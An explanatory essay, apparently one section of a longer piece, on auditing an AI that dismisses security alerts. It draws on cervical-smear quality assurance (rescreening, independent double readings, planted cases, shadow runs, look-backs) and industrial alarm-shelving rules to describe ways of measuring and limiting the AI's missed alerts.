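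In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* described laboratories that missed abnormal smears, and Congress responded with a law in 1988 (Moriarty, Fatheree and Laucirica, 2009, *Cytology PT*). Current US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories to review at least 10% of the cases that technicians call negative. A supervisor or an experienced technician must finish the review before the laboratory reports the results, and the laboratory must record the findings.

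The rescreened cases must come at random from the total caseload but also include women with a higher risk of cervical cancer. The high-risk slides distort the error rate, and according to CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), only random rescreening can give a laboratory's false-negative rate. Laboratories also define high risk differently. In Goyal's survey, *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025), 78.5% of laboratories included patients with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year, and 67.3% included those with a recent abnormal biopsy. Error rates from such mixed samples can't be used to compare laboratories fairly.

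In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, then rereads the other 980 and finds five more. Its false-negative rate is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, the level above which CDC suggests investigating. The calculation assumes the second reader misses nothing.

That assumption was badly wrong. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analyzed 25,124 slides from a trial of AutoPap, a machine that screens smears. Routine human rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. Human rescreening found 11 cases and lowered the laboratories' false-negative rate by less than one percentage point. Rescreening with AutoPap found 80 cases and removed more than a quarter of the misses.

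If CDC's second reader also recognized only 27% of the missed slides, the five found would imply about 18 or 19 misses, and a false-negative rate of 48% instead of 20%. At that rate, a laboratory that rereads only a tenth of its negatives catches less than 3% of its misses. Rereading was therefore nearly useless for catching misses, and the error rates calculated from it were falsely reassuring. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger write in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009) that most American laboratories reported sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%.

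Second readers probably do badly partly because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier and because a colleague has already overlooked these slides. If analysts who audit an AI's closures recognize only 30% of the real alerts they check, an audit of 300 closures that finds no misses is consistent with up to 200 misses, rather than 60.

High agreement can hide the same weakness. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), a Chinese study of about 700,000 women, cytologists agreed with more than 99% of an AI's normal classifications. But the CDC says rescreening generally finds lesions on fewer than 1% of negative slides anyway.

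British laboratories chose to rescreen every negative slide for 60 seconds rather than reread 10% of them at normal speed. Castanon (2020) explains in *Technological advances* that the two methods seemed equally good at preventing misses. The quick rescreen takes more work, because at the American limit of 100 slides in eight hours, a full reading takes about five minutes, so rereading a tenth of the negative slides averages only about half a minute per negative slide.

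Rereading a cervical smear slide cannot reveal abnormal cells that never reached it. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* (1974) describes how the Christie Hospital in Manchester addressed this by retesting a sample of women three months after a negative result. The researchers provisionally assumed that a woman's true condition would not change in that time. The equivalent for a closed sign-in alert is to phone the employee instead of rereading the logs. Collecting new evidence takes more work, but reviewing the same evidence again tends to repeat the original mistake.

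### Estimates from two independent readings

Two reviewers can measure each other's mistakes. Suppose two analysts separately examine the same batch of alerts. One finds 40 attacks and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The first analyst's 40 attacks are a test for the second, who recognized 24 of them, or 60%. If the second analyst recognizes 60% of all attacks, then 30 attacks are 60% of the total:

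total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Between them the analysts found 46, so both missed about four. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

The method requires a complete second review, and someone must confirm every finding. The analysts' false alarms would seldom match, so leaving them in the count would make the estimated total much too high.

The estimate also assumes that an attack one analyst misses is no harder than average for the other. If there are ten more attacks that look like routine backups and neither analyst recognizes any of them, the true total is 60, but the estimate is still 50. Two copies of the same language model, or two analysts with the same training, will often miss the same attacks. If the reviewers specialize in different attacks, the estimate is too high, because their findings overlap too little.

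Canadian and British laboratories use a version of this method called rapid prescreening. Renshaw and colleagues report that at McGill University's hospitals in Montreal, a technician looked at each of 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds. A different technician then read the slide in full without knowing the first result, and a pathologist settled any case that either had flagged.

The quick reader can miss many abnormal slides without biasing the estimate. If the quick reader flags 50 abnormal slides and the full reader misses ten of them, the full reader's miss rate is 20%, as the researchers' correction formula also gives. The Montreal laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, with individual technicians ranging from 64% to 100%. These figures are much closer than the rescreening figures to the results of the blinded studies, though they are still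 too high if some abnormal slides are hard for everyone to spot.

The order of the readings matters because the first reader sees both normal and abnormal slides, while a second reader's sensitivity can't be measured if the known abnormal slides have already been removed. A security team can use the same order by having an analyst quickly review a random set of alerts before the AI does.

However, measuring mistakes doesn't prevent them. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a public comment to American regulators, Gill (2012) argues that neither rapid prescreening nor rapid review produces a measurable, lasting improvement in screening quality.

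### Planted cases

A team can also create cases whose correct answer it already knows. At airports, threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. The software shows the screener that the item was fake if they flag the bag and records a miss if they let it through, so supervisors get a miss rate for each screener.

A security team can stage attacks on its own network so that its detectors raise ordinary alerts. If these attacks produce 50 alerts and the AI closes five of them, its estimated false-negative rate is 10%, with a plausible range from 3% to 22%. Without staged attacks, analysts would have to read all 6,000 alerts the AI closed that week to find five real ones. Staging attacks saves analysts the most reading when real attacks are rarest.

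Staging attacks takes skilled people, though, and somebody has to keep a list of what they did, because analysts may otherwise waste days investigating an exercise. But analysts who have the list may dismiss a real intruder as part of the test.

Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Testers often use public tools whose traces the AI's developers have also studied, while real intruders try to look ordinary. Similarly, a fake gun inserted into an X-ray image may have sharper edges than a real one, or the screener may have seen the same image before. Suppose an AI misses 4% of familiar attacks and 16% of unfamiliar ones, and real attacks are split evenly between the two. Its true miss rate is 10%, but a test that uses only familiar attacks would put it at 4%.

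Knowing about the test can also change the result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires American smear readers to take examinations with known slides and score at least 90%. Gill calls this "an artificial exercise unrelated to real world screening circumstances".

Planted cases can also be used more modestly, to test the auditors. Castanon mentions that at least two Welsh laboratories slipped known positive slides into the pile for rapid review. If a security team hides 20 known attacks among its audit samples over several months and the analysts recognize only six, the team can correct its count of missed attacks by multiplying it by about three.

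### Shadow running

During shadow running, when an AI runs in the background before launch, analysts should review every alert without seeing which ones the AI would have closed. In four weeks, the team in the example would collect 200 real alerts. The AI would have closed about 20 of them, a miss rate of 10%, with a range from 6% to 15%.

The analysts do no extra work, so the cost is up to $480,000 for four weeks of reviews that the AI would have made unnecessary. The method is slow where attacks are rare. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, the team would need almost four years to collect 200 real ones. The method also cannot detect attacks that the analysts miss, and its result describes only the alerts and attackers of those weeks.

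Cervical screening is again the best documented case. In May 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap for a job very similar to that of a modern AI that dismisses alerts. According to beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, which reproduces the approval record, the machine could classify up to 25% of slides as needing no further review. It also had to select at least 15% for a second human reading, and laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated high-risk.

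*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a later British trial, tested what such a machine would miss. Both people and automated systems assessed 48,271 samples, and doctors treated each woman according to the worse result. One system, FocalPoint, marked 22% of its slides as needing no further review. People read those slides anyway, so the researchers could count the cases that would have been missed if the slides had gone unread. The slides contained 3.1% of the detected cases of serious precancer or cancer, so a slide in that group was about one seventh as likely as an average slide to come from a woman with detected disease. The count leaves out disease that every reading missed.

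The trial also tested automation that selects suspicious areas of a slide for a person to examine. This was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading, mostly because people failed to recognize abnormal cells that the machine had selected. So Kitchener and colleagues recommended against this assistance but considered the dismissals very reliable, even if laboratories kept some quick human review as a check.

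The NHS screening program then approved the machine's dismissals, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies All Clear Samples*, and Wales began using them in October 2012. Castanon writes that people there had to check only about 20% of the samples the machine called negative. This stopped being the main form of screening in September 2018, when Wales began testing samples for the virus that causes most cervical cancer before anyone looks at the cells. That left far fewer slides to read.

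A team can keep part of a shadow run going after launch by sending a random 5% of alerts to analysts whatever the AI decides. If these alerts look like any others in the queue, analysts will read them with their usual care, whereas auditors who know that an AI has already called every alert they review harmless may read less carefully.

### Look-backs after a discovered case

When a missed incident is discovered, investigators can work backward to the alerts the AI dismissed. For example, a security team that discovers an intruder can list the accounts and computers involved, search for alerts about them that the AI closed, and find out why it closed them. The team can then search for other closures with the same pattern, which may reveal a second intruder. This takes little work because few incidents are discovered.

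When a patient has a serious abnormal result, an American laboratory must reexamine all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. If it finds an important mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report.

Hindsight makes such reviews unreliable, because a reviewer who knows that a woman developed cancer will look harder and see more. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) tried to prevent this. They linked Polish screening records to the national cancer registry and found 613 negative smears from women diagnosed with cancer within 42 months. They mixed the slides they could obtain with randomly chosen ones, and three senior pathologists examined the set without knowing which were which.

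At least two of the three experts judged 54.6% of the 374 smears that preceded cancer to be abnormal, along with 23.9% of the comparison slides, which were randomly chosen from those originally passed as normal. Some of those comparison slides may have been real misses, but few of the women can have had cancer, and the experts often disagreed with one another. Without the comparison slides, the original readers would have seemed at fault for more than half of the negative results that preceded cancer, but the rate for those smears was only about 31 percentage points higher than the rate for the comparison slides.

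The Polish researchers never received some of the slides. Several laboratories had already destroyed theirs, as the law allowed, and one refused to send any. Security teams face the same problem with data. If a breach takes 241 days to identify and contain, as in the IBM estimate mentioned earlier, a company that deletes closed alerts after 90 days will usually have lost the earliest alerts by then.

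A look-back also can't replace random sampling, because it starts only from harm that somebody noticed.

### Limits on the power to dismiss

All these checks find errors after the AI has made them, and they miss most errors. Organizations can also restrict what a dismissal does. Refineries and chemical plants have long needed such restrictions. A faulty sensor may set off an alarm every few seconds, so operators have to silence it to work, but if they forget that it is silenced, they may miss a real leak.

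Under ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, operators can "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited time before the control system brings it back. The system logs shelved alarms and keeps them on a list that operators can check. Engineers can also program the system to suppress alarms that are expected in known situations, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. Taking an alarm out of service for maintenance requires authorization and a record.

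Expiry dates work better for suppression rules than for individually closed alerts. If every closed alert came back after a month, the AI would save no work. Suppose instead that a rule hides 500 alerts a week about a nightly backup. Reading them all would cost $520,000 a year. If the rule expires every three months and an analyst checks 20 of its alerts before renewing it, the checks cost $1,600 a year. They might also catch an intruder who has started to imitate the backup.

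An AI's decision to close an alert should be easy to reverse. Suppose an AI closes an alert about a foreign sign-in, and two days later another alert shows the same account copying files. The system can automatically reopen the first alert and send both to an analyst. This works only if closed alerts remain searchable, which is a strong reason to mark alerts as resolved instead of hiding them.

An AI can be barred from dismissing some cases, as AutoPap was with high-risk slides. A security team might forbid its AI to close any alert about administrator rights. Such alerts are few, so reading them all takes little time, and wrongly closing one does the most damage.

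Finally, a team can make what the AI is allowed to do depend on its audit results. In American smear laboratories, a supervisor sets each technician's daily slide limit based partly on the 10% review, and reconsiders it at least every six months. A security team could likewise let its AI close one kind of alert at first and add others as the checks accumulate. The team should decide in advance which audit results would lead it to withdraw a permission. When U.S. Bank's tests kept finding suspicious activity below its alert limits, the bank had no such rule, and it stopped the tests.
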